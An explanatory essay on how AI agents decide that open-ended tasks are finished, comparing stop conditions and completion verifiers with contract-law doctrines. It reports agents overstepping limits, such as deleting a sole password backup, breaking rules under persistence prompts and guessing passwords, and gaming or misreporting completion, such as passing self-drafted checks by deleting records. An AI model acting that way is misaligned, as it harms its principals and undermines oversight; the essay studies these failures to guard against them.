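# How an AI agent should decide that an open-ended task is finished

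## What makes a task open-ended, and the two ways of ending it wrongly

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as searching files, editing a database, running a program or sending an email. Most current agents consist of a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and software that executes the actions the model picks. People now give agents whole tasks and come back later for the result, so often nobody is watching when the work should end.

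A task is open-ended if its instruction doesn't say what result, amount of effort or date ends it. "Research our competitors" and "tidy my inbox" are open-ended. "Make these three failing tests pass" is not, because it ends when the three tests pass. An agent doing an open-ended task still needs a stopping condition, which is a criterion that ends the work once it is met, and has to get it from somewhere other than the instruction.

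A firm might tell an AI agent, "Clean up our customer records before we move to the new system." The firm has 50,000 records, including an unknown number of duplicates. The agent can change or delete any record, and it has an email tool. The instruction doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or a budget, and "before we move" implies a deadline but gives no date. "Clean up" might mean merging duplicates, correcting postcodes as well, or deleting customers who last bought something in 2009. A new employee would face the same gaps but would probably soon ask someone about them.

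### The loop, and what ends it

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines a loop as AI agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met. The definition doesn't specify where the stop condition comes from.

Anthropic's developer documentation describes a cycle in which the model receives an instruction and replies with text, requests to use tools, or both. A tool is any function the software lets the model call, such as "read this file". The software runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second it reads the two relevant files. On the third it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fourth it reports success in a sentence and requests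 no tool, so the loop ends.

That rule doesn't refer to the tests, so the loop would have ended the same way if the model had written the same sentence after the second turn. GitHub explains in the documentation for its Copilot coding tool that the surrounding program only runs tools and calls the model again, and the model decides when to stop. GitHub also uses separate signals for "the loop has ended and the system is ready for the next message" and for a completed task. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) criticizes the usual stop signals as easy to produce and backed by little evidence, giving the example of a model that emits the word "done".

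In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) examined 17 widely used frameworks for building AI agents and found that in 13 of them the model generates the signal to continue or stop. Usually the model signals that it is finished by not requesting a tool, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's toolkits. Some frameworks instead provide a "finish" tool that the model calls when it considers the work complete, and a few check the model's text for an agreed phrase.

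In three frameworks a runtime rule ends the loop, meaning that the software running the loop determines from its own records when to stop. LlamaIndex stops when a step in the developer's workflow returns a stop event. Dify stops when a set condition holds or the loop reaches a maximum count or an exit step. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel stops after five rounds by default. Wang and colleagues left the seventeenth framework, CrewAI, unclassified because its documentation gives a cap on rounds but no rule for normal completion. They chose the 17 frameworks to cover the field and did not sample them, so 13 out of 17 is not the market share of frameworks that leave the decision to the model, but it does show that doing so is ordinary practice. In a separate experiment, they found that almost every model they tested reported its progress reliably at some stages of a task and unreliably at others.

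Developers usually back up these signals with limits on steps and cost. Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer cap the number of turns or the money spent. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own, which Anthropic warns can take a long time on open-ended prompts such as "improve this codebase". But a cap can also stop a run too early. In the test-fixing example, a limit of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. When a run reaches its limit, the turns or money have run out, but the task may or may not be finished.

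Anthropic's software labels such a run an error, but labels in other systems can be misleading. Wang and colleagues read the source code of OpenHands, an open-source coding system, and found that a reply with text and no tool request sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the current task. The code has a separate "stuck" status. An AI agent that stopped halfway through the customer records could therefore be logged as finished.

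### Stopping early, running on and straying

Premature stopping is ending work, or reporting success, before the task is done. Overrun is continuing to work after the task is done or is no longer worth doing. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its catalogue of failures, drawn from records of failed runs, as "premature termination" and "termination miss".

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tested AI agents on research tasks with several stages, reports a clear case of stopping too early. One model, Qwen3.7-max, wrote down a hypothesis, rejected an alternative, and stated what evidence would prove the hypothesis wrong. It then announced that it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. It had taken four turns and about 65 seconds. It scored zero, having written no experiment code.

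A premature stop in the customer records could be much harder to notice than that failure. The AI agent might merge all records that share an email address, then report that the database is clean. But Jon Smith and Jonathan Smith are the same man with two email addresses, so he is still listed as two customers, and the firm finds out after the move.

The most extreme form of overrun is a loop that nothing reliably ends. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches the code of AI agents for such loops. It flagged 74 cases across 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. In one, the software kept calling the model for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, and each search made the message history longer and the next call more expensive. Most frameworks offer caps that would prevent this, but developers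 leave them out, set them badly or attach them to the wrong part of the program. Unbounded loops look rare, since they were confirmed in under one percent of the repositories. However, the count omits more ordinary overrun, because the study excluded cases where the agent merely makes no progress and the code alone does not reveal it.

Suppose the AI agent has merged every clear duplicate and put the addresses in order. It then keeps loosening its matching rule and searching again, merging records that resemble each other less and less. A father and son who share a name and address become one customer. Running too long costs money, but the worse problem here is that the later merges undo the agent's earlier work.

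An out-of-scope action is one the principal (the person or organisation for whom the task is done) did not authorise, expressly or by implication, even if it serves the task. This third error can occur even in a run that stops at the right moment, because it concerns what the agent does along the way. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for its tests as an action that the instruction does not explicitly or implicitly authorise and that either changes something or reads something sensitive. The paper's leading illustration is similar to the customer records example. A user casually asks for a tidy-up of a folder with five files: two pieces of junk, two project files, and an old backup holding the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding products in the illustration deleted the backup.

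How often agents take such actions depends heavily on the test. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks, but its scenarios were designed to provoke them, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use. In the customer records example, an agent might go out of scope by emailing 6,000 customers to ask which of two addresses is current. The email tool works and the replies would improve the data, but the firm never agreed to write to its customers about the state of its database.

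### Why curing one error can feed another

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what other effects follow from telling an AI agent not to stop, the obvious cure for premature stopping. They ran 12 openly available models in simulated workplaces, on tasks that nobody could complete in full without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked its second signature. In half of the matched runs, they added persistence: standing instructions to keep working, a sentence telling the agent to see the task through, and an automatic message that sent it back to work whenever it stopped short, up to six times.

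An instruction to persist, meant to prevent stopping too early, raised violations of rules in internal documents from 32.2% to 43.6% of runs. The median number of tool calls rose from 22 to 41. Under this instruction, 98.3% of the violations came after the AI agent had encountered the rule, so ignorance of the rule explains almost none of them. Lee and colleagues built every task around a conflict between goal and rule, so their figures show how agents behave when a conflict arises, not how often one does.

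The opposite remedy is to make stopping easier. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave AI agents software repairs and then broke the working environment, for instance by making the source folder read-only. Where only outside help could restore progress, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to establish that, yet a third still used all 80 steps they were allowed. Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a human. The share of runs that used every step fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and unsafe requests made after the agent had enough evidence, such as guessing passwords, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. However, a few agents handed over problems that would have cleared on a retry. This looks like a good trade, and it is a reason not to assume that reducing late stopping increases early stopping by the same amount.

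Training runs into the same difficulty. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) compares several ways of training a model to keep asking questions while a task is unfinished and to stop once it is finished. Every version that did better at one did worse at the other. The paper's account of one method, which trains the model to imitate successful attempts, suggests why. This method discards the hard cases in which every attempt failed, and those cases would have taught the model that stopping was wrong. The remaining examples give the model no way to tell a hard situation from a finished one.

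The same model can stop too early on one task and do too much on another. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, GPT-6 Astra may stop to ask a question when the user expects it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on, and it may also run broader tests than a small coding task requires. OpenAI provides instructions that developers can paste in, including one to persist until the user's goal is complete, except when a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. Someone had to anticipate the need for that exception, and whether it applies can depend on the circumstances. An email to 6,000 customers is irreversible, but whether a merged record is depends on the backups.

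### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Writing the limits down helps. In one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, took no out-of-scope actions when Qu and colleagues' prompts spelled out what the user had agreed to. When the researchers removed only that statement, the rate rose to 17.1%.

Nobody can write down everything. The firm would have to foresee the father and son, the forty companies that share one office address, the customer who changed her name after a divorce and the record that a court has ordered it to keep, and decide each case in advance. Long before it finished, it would have spent more than cleaning the records by hand would cost. It could not foresee some cases at all. For others, it could only write a rule that nobody could check, such as "merge two records when a sensible person would".

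Courts faced this problem long ago with contracts, which are agreements they will enforce. A contract fixes what each side owes the other, and it may arise from a signed document, a conversation or conduct.

A party breaches a contract when it fails, without legal excuse, to do what the contract requires. The usual remedy is enough money to put the other side in the position it would have been in if the contract had been properly performed.

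An incomplete contract is an agreement that does not specify what each side owes in every possible situation. In practice every contract is incomplete, for the same reasons that the firm's instruction is. A building contract may specify the make of the pipes but not what each side owes if the diggers uncover an old well.

Courts seldom throw out such an agreement. They fill the gap, often with an implied term, which they treat as part of the agreement although nobody wrote it down. A common example is a builder's duty to work with reasonable care.

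A default rule applies unless the parties choose a different one. Under American sales law, for example, a seller normally delivers goods at the seller's own place of business if the contract names no other place. The parties can change that with one sentence in the contract, so the rule also determines which side has to ask for a different place.

The firm's instruction has gaps, as contracts do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have made the same comparison for AI alignment in general. The firm has no contract with the program and cannot sue it, but the way courts fill gaps in contracts might still apply.

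In law, an agent is a person with legal power to act for another, the principal. Brokers and attorneys are examples, and a deal they make within that power binds the principal. An AI agent is a program, and calling it an agent does not give it that power. Some people who work for a principal are not legal agents either. A builder, for example, owes the owner a house but ordinarily cannot sign contracts in the owner's name. Here, "performer" means whoever owes the work, whether a contractor, a legal agent or an AI agent.

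Courts have no single rule for when a performer's work is over. They have at least five, and each could stop the AI agent at a different point in the 50,000 records:

1. The work is finished when it meets every stated term.
2. The work is finished when it substantially serves its purpose, small defects aside.
3. The work is finished when the principal accepts it.
4. The work is finished when more effort is not worth its cost.
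5. The work is finished when the performer's authority to act ends, whatever state the records are in.

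## Finished when every stated term is met

Under the strictest rule in contract law, work is finished only when the performer has done everything the contract states, and the other side need not pay until then. Courts apply this rule less widely than they once did, and its results can be harsh. It is attractive for AI agents because it doesn't let them do most of the work, decide that the rest didn't matter and declare the job finished.

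### Sailors, goods and subleases

In *Cutter v Powell* (1795), an English court awarded nothing to the estate of Cutter, a second mate who died during a voyage from Jamaica to Liverpool. His employer had promised him thirty guineas, nearly four times the ordinary rate, if he carried on with his duties for the whole voyage. His estate asked for a reasonable sum for the work he had done, but the obligation was "entire", meaning that payment for any of the work depended on completing all of it.

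The judges considered more than the document. Lord Kenyon, in judy.legal's *Cutter v Powell*, said he would be extremely sorry to decide against what merchants had taken such contracts to mean. But the court found no settled custom, so it relied on the contract's wording. "This is a written contract, and it speaks for itself," said Justice Ashhurst. The high pay makes the decision easier to defend, since Cutter had arguably accepted the risk of earning nothing in return for it. Stoliar, a legal scholar, agreed that this was a "great case", but also described its later decline, which was steeper in the United States than in England.

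Under the perfect tender rule in American sales law, a buyer may reject a whole delivery if the goods "fail in any respect to conform to the contract" (New York State Senate, *Buyer's Rights on Improper Delivery*, 2014). If a firm orders 500 blue folders and 499 arrive, it can send them all back. The rule comes from section 2-601 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations. The same section makes exceptions for deliveries in instalments and for contracts that limit the buyer's remedies. Under other sections, a seller can often replace defective goods if there is still time, and a buyer who has already accepted the goods can generally return them only if the defect substantially reduces their value.

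In the leading New York case on strict terms, Oppenheimer & Co. agreed to sublet offices to another firm, Oppenheim, Appel, Dixon & Co., but there would be no sublease "unless and until" Oppenheimer delivered the main landlord's written consent to some building work by a deadline. On the last day, according to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries, Oppenheimer's lawyer telephoned to say that the landlord had consented. The written consent was not delivered, and the next day the other firm called the deal off. A jury found that Oppenheimer had substantially performed (roughly, that it had done what mattered) and awarded it $1.2 million. The trial judge threw out the award, an appeal court restored it, and in 1995 New York's highest court threw it out again. Unlike Cutter's estate, which lost the pay for work he had already done, Oppenheimer lost a deal.

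The landlord's written consent was an express condition, an event the parties agreed must happen before a duty arises. Laughlin (2024), in *Disproportionate Forfeiture*, explains that this decided the case because express conditions must be met to the letter. When the parties have only exchanged promises, the law supplies a condition that substantial performance satisfies. If the wording is ambiguous, courts prefer to read it as a promise. Judge Graffeo, writing for the same New York court in *MHR Capital Partners LP v Presstek, Inc* (2009), enforced another condition that had not been met. The passage that Midpage (2009) reproduces lists "if", "unless" and "until" as words that plainly create an express condition.

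"Clean up our customer records" contains none of those words. A court would probably treat it as asking for a promise to do the work. The strict rule would then apply only if the firm added a term such as "the job is not finished until no duplicates remain".

Firms that do add such words can regret it. Laughlin's main example is Harvard, which lost insurance cover for a lawsuit over its admissions because it notified the insurer after the policy's deadline. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that it didn't matter whether the insurer already knew of the lawsuit or was harmed by the delay. But under the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, a court may excuse an unmet condition that would otherwise cause a disproportionate loss, unless the condition was a material part of the bargain. Laughlin wants courts to use this principle more, and to excuse late notice whenever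 the delay did the insurer no harm.

### Why firms might want strict terms

The simplest argument for strictness is that the parties chose the words. Oppenheimer could have asked for a clause that accepted consent by telephone. A court that accepts a phone call anyway changes the negotiated deal in one side's favor.

Strict terms are also easy for outsiders to check. A stranger can find out in a minute whether a signed letter arrived by a certain date. It is harder to judge whether a phone call was as good as a letter, because that depends on why the other firm wanted the letter, and by the time of the lawsuit both sides have a reason to misremember. The performer has the strongest reason to consider the missing part a minor detail, and under a strict term it doesn't get to make that judgment.

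*Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (Schwartz and Scott, 2003) makes the best-known economic case for holding business firms to the text of their contracts. Schwartz and Scott accept that a court will get closer to what the parties meant if it also hears about their negotiations, earlier drafts, past dealings and trade customs, but they argue that firms usually don't want to pay for this. In one example, a seller must prepare machines before delivery and the parties disagree about how much preparation the contract requires. A court that sees little beyond the contract, a dictionary and an account of what the seller did will sometimes demand too much and sometimes too little. If it is right on average, the errors cancel out, and a firm that cares about its average profit gains nothing from a long trial that makes each decision more accurate. Schwartz and Scott make an exception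 for contracts so important that one bad reading could ruin the firm.

The errors don't cancel when the test is all or nothing. Suppose the seller delivers exactly what the contract required, and write k for the price and r for the smaller sum the seller can negotiate if the buyer is allowed to reject the goods. With probability β the court is certain to read the contract correctly. Otherwise it is equally likely to require too little, the right amount or too much. Only the last of these hurts the seller, and nothing makes up for it, because a court that requires too little doesn't award more than the price. The seller's expected payment is therefore

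βk + (1 − β)(⅔k + ⅓r).

If the price is $100, the fallback is $40 and β is one half, the seller can expect $90 instead of the $100 contract price. Schwartz and Scott call this the "knife-edge" of the perfect tender rule. They say firms commonly avoid it with a warranty clause under which the seller repairs or replaces defective goods and the buyer gives up the right to reject them. So even traders who like fixed terms often choose a less severe consequence for missing one.

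In *Contract Interpretation Redux* (2010), Schwartz and Scott replied to their critics. They stressed that courts should interpret contracts by their text only as a default rule, and that firms write more carefully when they know a court will look at little beyond the text. They counted 38 American states that interpret contracts this way and nine that consider more context, although other scholars have classified some of those states the opposite way.

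### A gate in front of "complete"

Software can hold an AI agent to every stated term of a task, roughly as a strict court holds a contractor to a contract. A verifier is a check outside the agent's own judgment that accepts or rejects its claim to have finished. In Jason Liu's *When May an Agent Stop?* (August 2026), the verifier is an ordinary program that always gives the same result for the same input, and only it can authorise the status "complete". Liu calls the method Evidence-Carrying Termination.

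Suppose the task is to find out what a firm's northern branch sold in March. The method would work like this:

1. Someone writes the requirements before the run. Here they call for one figure, for the northern branch, from 1 to 31 March, calculated by adding up invoices and correct to the nearest dollar. The AI agent does not write them during the run.
2. As the AI agent works, the software enters each tool call in a ledger. Each entry, called a receipt, records which tool ran, whether the call succeeded, what value came back, and which branch and dates it covers. It also holds hashes, short codes calculated from the data that reveal any later change.
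3. When the AI agent is ready to stop, it submits a certificate. This gives the answer, say $41,200, lists the receipts behind it and names the calculation, in this case a sum. Two more hashes tie the certificate to this task and this ledger.
4. The verifier compares the certificate with the requirements and the ledger. It rejects a certificate that leaves out a required answer, cites a receipt that doesn't exist, relies on a failed call or uses February's invoices.
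5. The verifier then replays the calculation. It adds up the invoices itself and checks that the total matches.

If everything passes, the verifier returns "complete". If anything fails, including the verifier itself, the result is "continue", and a rejected certificate comes back with codes that identify the fault. This is much less harsh than the outcome for Cutter's estate, because an AI agent has no wages to lose and a rejection usually means taking another turn. The rule is therefore closer to a seller's right to replace defective goods than to an entire obligation, and one of the main objections to strict rules in human contracts doesn't apply.

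Liu lists earlier systems with gates of this kind, including Goal-Autopilot, which accepts "done" only after running checks, and LongHorizon-Harness, which accepts it only if an audited record of the task's state supports it. He contributes a particular combination of receipts, scope checks and replay, and two experiments on it.

The first experiment used frozen snapshots of tasks at the moment of stopping. Liu took 36 artificial data tasks, such as looking up a value or ranking the top few items, and introduced eight faults into each, which made 288 cases where stopping would have been wrong. Evidence-Carrying Termination accepted none of them. The main comparison, a checking component from an existing system, accepted 252. Simply believing the model's completion signal also produced 252 wrong acceptances. A language model that read the full record of each run accepted 56, but it also refused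 to accept half of the 36 sound cases, while Evidence-Carrying Termination accepted them all.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Liu designed the faults to match the verifier's checks and acknowledges that this favours the verifier. When he switched off the check for missing answers, the verifier accepted all 36 cases that lacked one. The experiment shows that the checks catch the errors they were written to catch, but not how many other errors there are.

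The second experiment is better evidence, because an AI agent had to keep working after a rejection. Liu ran new tasks from two starting points, one where the evidence was already complete and one where something recoverable was missing. Each run allowed up to four decisions and three more tool calls. From the incomplete starting point, the existing system's full controller stopped prematurely in 40 of 66 runs, while Evidence-Carrying Termination never did. Across both starting points, Evidence-Carrying Termination reached a properly supported answer in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 for the controller.

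The gate eliminated false completions in these tests but barely increased the amount of finished work. Of its 132 runs, 35 ended without a supported answer. An openly unfinished run is still much better for a firm that would otherwise have relied on a wrong figure. Compared with the controller, the gate added an average of 0.90 decision turns per run, nearly doubling the number, but only 2.34 seconds and about a quarter of a cent. However, the tasks were small and synthetic, and Liu tested only one model setup. A gate on a week's work could add far more time and expense if each rejection sent the AI agent back through thousands of records.

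A strict gate can also be impossible to satisfy. In *Tak Chio Cheong v Jinghong Zhu*, a New York case, an agreement to sell a house required an appraisal from a named company. The plaintiff never obtained it and argued that this had been impossible. The court replied that the parties could have foreseen the problem and provided for it. An AI agent told to check every address against a service that has since closed would be in the same position, and would keep getting "continue" until its budget ran out. Liu leaves the status "stuck" to a separate rule because a failed check does not show whether more work could fix the problem.

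### Who writes the requirements

Liu's guarantee is that every required answer in an accepted certificate has valid support in the record, provided that the requirements express what the principal wants and the software records the evidence faithfully. The verifier can accept a certificate for work that nobody would call finished if the requirements leave something out.

Schwartz and Scott's theory has the same limit. They consider contracts in which the parties have written down a solution and a court must interpret it, and they expressly exclude cases where a court must fill a gap. An open-ended task has no written term for when to stop, and an agent can't derive one from either the economic argument for strict reading or the experimental results for strict gates.

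One reply is that the AI agent should draft the term itself. Before changing anything, it would look through a sample of the 50,000 customer records, propose a test for when they are clean and ask the firm to approve it. The proposal might be:

- No two records share an email address.
- Every postcode is real and matches its street.
- Every customer who has ordered since 2020 still has a record.

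The firm could read this list in a minute and might change 2020 to 2015. This review is a good idea, and it takes so little effort that it should probably be normal practice for any long task. It also lets the firm decide what the task requires. Schwartz and Scott argue that the parties to a contract know better than a court what accuracy is worth to them. Similarly, the firm knows better than the AI agent which errors would hurt its business. Liu's separation between worker and requirements is also preserved, as long as the AI agent isn't allowed to change the list after the firm approves it.

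But approved criteria can still be wrong. Jon Smith's two records have different email addresses, so they would pass the first test and stay separate. A father and son who share an email address would fail it, and the AI agent could pass only by merging two real people's records or changing one of their addresses. Without the third test, the agent could pass the first two by deleting every record. Even with it, the agent could delete customers who last ordered in 2019 and still pass verification. Someone at the firm has to notice these problems when reading the criteria, even though the list is short and looks sensible.

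Letting the AI agent draft the terms also gives it back some of the power that strict terms were meant to remove. An agent that has sampled the data has a better idea than the firm of which tests would be hard to pass. Even if it isn't trying to cheat, its list may be easy to pass, because it will naturally propose tests that a database query can answer. For example, if the firm wants no customer to appear twice, the agent may propose the test "no two records share an email address" because a program can check it. The firm should at least see its goal and the proposed test side by side, with some examples of records that pass the test but belong to the same customer.

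Some problems will appear only during the work. The AI agent may find forty companies registered at one office address and sharing one contact email. The approved list would require merging them, which would be absurd, so the list has to change. But letting the AI agent request changes freely would be dangerous, because it could ask to drop whatever it had failed to do. Schwartz and Scott suggest testing a contract change made under pressure by asking whether the parties would have wanted to be bound by it if they had foreseen the situation at the start. An exception for the forty companies easily passes this test. A request to tolerate 2,000 remaining duplicates because the AI agent has used most of its budget fails, unless the firm decides that the remaining work isn't worth paying for.

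Even a well-drafted list leaves awkward cases. Suppose the firm changes the first test to "no customer appears twice", and the AI agent resolves everything except 200 pairs of records that may refer to the same person. The database doesn't contain enough information to settle them, and the agent isn't allowed to contact the customers, so it cannot honestly certify that the test is met. Under a strict rule the job stays unfinished, even though the firm could move the other records to the new system tomorrow and lose almost nothing.

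## Finished when the purpose is substantially served

In American and English law, the job would probably count as finished despite the 200 doubtful pairs. Under the doctrine of substantial performance, someone whose work has only minor defects can claim the price, less compensation for the defects, unless the parties made full completion an express condition. This rule would give an AI agent a stopping condition it could meet in a messy database, provided someone can tell which defects are minor.

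### The wrong pipe

The leading American case is *Jacob & Youngs v Kent* (1921). Jacob & Youngs, a building company, built a country house for George Kent at a cost of just over $77,000. Work ended in June 1914 and Kent moved in. The specifications called for wrought-iron pipe "of Reading manufacture", and in March 1915 Kent learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. His architect told the builder to redo the plumbing. By then most of the pipe was inside the walls, so replacing it would have meant demolishing large parts of a finished house. The builder refused and sued for the remaining $3,483.46, about 4.5% of the cost.

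The builder offered to prove that the other brands matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost. The trial judge refused to hear this evidence and directed a verdict for Kent. New York's highest court found for the builder by four votes to three.

Judge Cardozo's majority opinion, which appears in Open Casebook's *Breach*, treats the wrong pipe as a breach, so the builder owed Kent whatever it had cost him. Kent also wanted to keep the last payment, but Cardozo thought that people who leave the matter open in their contract rarely intend a trivial, innocent mistake to justify withholding payment. Doing so would be especially harsh on a builder, who can't take back a house as a seller can take back rejected goods. Courts should therefore weigh the purpose of the broken term, the owner's wishes, the excuse for the departure and the cruelty of enforcing the term strictly.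 Kent could have made every term a condition of payment, but the contract had to say so clearly.

An owner can usually claim the cost of fixing a defect. Cardozo made an exception where that cost is grossly out of proportion to the good the repair would do. Suppose a contract calls for foundations of Vermont granite, and a subcontractor mistakenly uses some New Hampshire granite of the same quality. The owner gets the difference in value between the building as specified and the building as built, not the cost of replacing the foundations. For Kent's pipe, that difference was little or nothing.

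Kent's contract also required the builder to replace defective work. When Kent lost and asked for another hearing, the New York Court of Appeals replied in *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921) that this promise still bound the builder, but that the owner could get only damages for a trivial and innocent defect.

Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the defect was neither trivial nor innocent. The house needed 2,000 to 2,500 feet of pipe. The builder's superintendent and the plumbers' foreman checked the first delivery, about 1,000 feet, and found it was all Reading pipe. After that, the foreman ordered by length without naming a maker, and nobody checked again. When the plumbers later uncovered about 900 feet, only 70 feet was Reading pipe. McLaughlin considered this neglect so gross that it amounted to intent. He also thought it irrelevant whether the other pipe was just as good,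 because Kent was entitled to the brand he had asked for even if his reason was "a mere whim".

McLaughlin's facts suggest that the majority was generous to call the defect an oversight. Still, Kent lived in the house for nine months before he complained about the pipe, and a ruling in his favor would have let him keep nearly $3,500 for a defect that cost him almost nothing.

### Why no percentage is the rule

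A failure is "material" if it is serious enough to release the other side from paying. If a builder's failure is material, the builder has not substantially performed. Section 241 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts lists five circumstances for a court to consider, which come down to these questions:

1. How much of the benefit it reasonably expected will the injured party lose? In building cases, defects that affect the structure count heavily.
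2. Can money make up for the loss? This is harder if nobody can prove how large the loss is.
3. How much will the performer lose if the court treats the failure as material? A builder who has finished a house has more at stake than a seller who can sell the rejected goods to someone else.
4. How likely is the performer to put the failure right? Reasonable assurances count, and so does the performer's ability to pay for the repair.
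5. Did the performer act in good faith and deal fairly?

The official comments reject any simple rule based on the ratio of the loss to the price. In one illustration, a seller has 300 crates of onions ready but can get only 240 onto the ship. The buyer may refuse all 240, even though they make up 80% of the order, partly because the seller still has onions to sell.

Two English cases can be misread as setting a percentage threshold. In *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), Hoenig decorated and furnished a flat for £750, and a faulty bookcase and wardrobe would cost £55 to fix, about 7% of the price. The Court of Appeal held that he had substantially performed the contract, so he could claim the outstanding £350 less the £55. Lord Justice Somervell thought the case was borderline.

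In *Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972), Bolton installed central heating for £560. The system left the house too cold and gave off fumes, and Bolton refused to correct it. Repairs would cost £174, or about 31% of the price. According to isurv's *Bolton v Mahadeva*, the first judge awarded Bolton the price less the cost of repairs. The Court of Appeal awarded him nothing, and Lord Justice Sachs stressed "the general ineffectiveness of it for its primary purpose". Isaacs could live in his flat with a bad wardrobe, but a heating system that leaves the house too cold has failed even if the repair is cheap.

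In *Breach of Contract* (1973), the Canadian lawyer J.E. Côté argued that the Bolton decision confused bad work with unfinished work. If a builder puts up a $1,000 garage with defects that someone else can fix for $200, the garage is worth $800 to the owner, and Côté saw no reason the owner should get it free. He also argued that an English court had allowed payment for equally bad work in 1916, but this comparison is weak because he measured the 1916 defects against the sum in dispute and Bolton's against the whole price. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to English law, also criticised the result in Bolton in 1983.

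Côté seems right about the money, because Mahadeva paid nothing for a heating system that he kept and could have made work for £174. But the Court of Appeal also seems right that the heating was unfinished, since the house was cold and full of fumes. The problem was that under the lump-sum rule, one finding decided both whether Bolton had done enough and whether he got paid. An AI agent has no price to claim, so only the first question applies, which makes the *Bolton* test easier to accept.

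English judges now read even the harsh old cases with this test in mind. Somervell pointed out that *Cutter v Powell* did not decide that an employer could refuse to pay a mate anything if he reached Liverpool but neglected some duty on the way. In a later case, according to isurv's *Holland Hannen & Cubitts v WHTSO*, Judge Newey said that the test for complete performance of an entire contract is substantial performance.

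### Half-built houses and finished ones

A builder who abandons the work gets no such help. In *Sumpter v Hedges* (1898), Sumpter agreed to build two houses and stables on Hedges's land for £560, did £333 worth of the work and ran out of money. Hedges finished the buildings himself, using materials that Sumpter had left on the site. The Court of Appeal made Hedges pay for those materials but nothing more for the half-built houses. He could have left the materials unused, but he had no such choice about the buildings, because nobody can be expected to keep a half-built house on his land.

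An AI agent that runs out of budget at record 30,000 could leave the firm in a similar position. Some orders might point to customer records that no longer exist, and the firm would have to finish the job. A backup would give the firm the choice that Hedges lacked. Working in batches of, say, 1,000 records would do the same, provided each batch is in a usable state before the next begins.

In the building trade, "practical completion" is the point at which the owner should take over a building. Michelmores, a law firm, says that after that point the owner can generally no longer claim agreed damages for delay, and the risk of damage to the building tends to pass to the owner. In 1970 Viscount Dilhorne, a senior English judge, said that the phrase meant finishing all the construction work and not just nearly all of it, as Way (2019) recounts in *Material breach of contract and practical completion*.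 Everyday practice is more relaxed. Someone walks round the building and lists small jobs for the builder to come back and do, such as fixing a sticking door or fitting a missing light switch. The British call this a snagging list and Americans call it a punch list.

In *Mears v Costplan* (2019), the English Court of Appeal considered how small those jobs must be. Mears had agreed to take a 21-year lease of two student blocks in Plymouth if they reached practical completion by a certain date. Haynes Boone's *It's All Over Now* (2019) reports that 55 or 56 of the rooms were at least 3% smaller than specified. The contract allowed a 3% tolerance, but the first judge held that exceeding it did not necessarily prevent practical completion or give Mears an automatic right to end the agreement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Is it ready yet (revisited)?* (2019). The Court of Appeal dismissed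 Mears's appeal.

The Court of Appeal nevertheless set a demanding standard. According to JD Supra, a defect can prevent practical completion only if it is patent, meaning a reasonable inspection would reveal it, and more than trifling. CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies meaning of "practical completion"* adds that a significant defect still counts even if people can use the building as intended. This is stricter than asking whether the work broadly serves its purpose, and it would suit an AI agent well. For example, the clean-up of a customer database would be unfinished if the database were still full of duplicates, even if the firm could take orders from it.

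### What an AI agent can give instead of money

In all these cases, work can be finished enough to stop even if it still has defects. Hoenig had finished the flat but had to allow £55 for defects in the furniture. The builder of a student block still has to fix the sticking door after handing over the keys. Software for AI agents often doesn't separate being finished from being free of defects. A run marked "finished" may have no place to record defects, and Liu's verifier returns only "complete" or "continue".

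A contractor usually makes up the shortfall with money or repairs. An AI agent has no money, and it may not be running when someone finds the defect. It can instead disclose the defects it knows about when it stops. For the customer records, it would hand over the 200 doubtful pairs with the evidence for and against each match.

Disclosure partly substitutes for compensation. If the agent lists the 200 doubtful pairs and a clerk needs three minutes for each, checking them takes ten hours. Without the list, someone would first have to find those pairs among more than 46,000 records, or the firm would never learn that they were there. The firm still has to pay for the ten hours, and whether it can recover any of that money from the company that supplied the AI agent depends on their contract.

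Paying for defects also gives a builder a reason to avoid them, whereas an AI agent loses nothing by disclosing its own. It could merge the easy duplicates, truthfully report 3,000 unresolved pairs and stop. Disclosing a serious defect therefore doesn't make it minor, just as putting a missing staircase on the snagging list doesn't make a building practically complete. An agent should fix a defect rather than just list it if the fix takes little effort and is within its instructions.

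Defects that the performer doesn't know about are harder to deal with. Damages cover these, because an owner can claim for a fault that turns up months later. An honest list of known defects in June 1914 would have left out Kent's pipe. But the builder could have reported, while the walls were still open, that its people had checked only the first 1,000 feet. An AI agent should likewise report what it left unchecked before the firm deletes the old database. A note that it compared names and email addresses but not phone numbers might be more useful than the list of 200 pairs.

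Even then, disclosure is only a partial replacement, because it depends on the agent keeping an accurate account of its own work. Wang and colleagues found that models report progress unreliably at some stages of a task, which is a reason to have ordinary software keep as much of that account as it can. A log of every merge, with the original records attached, would also let the firm reverse mistakes that nobody disclosed.

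### The records in numbers

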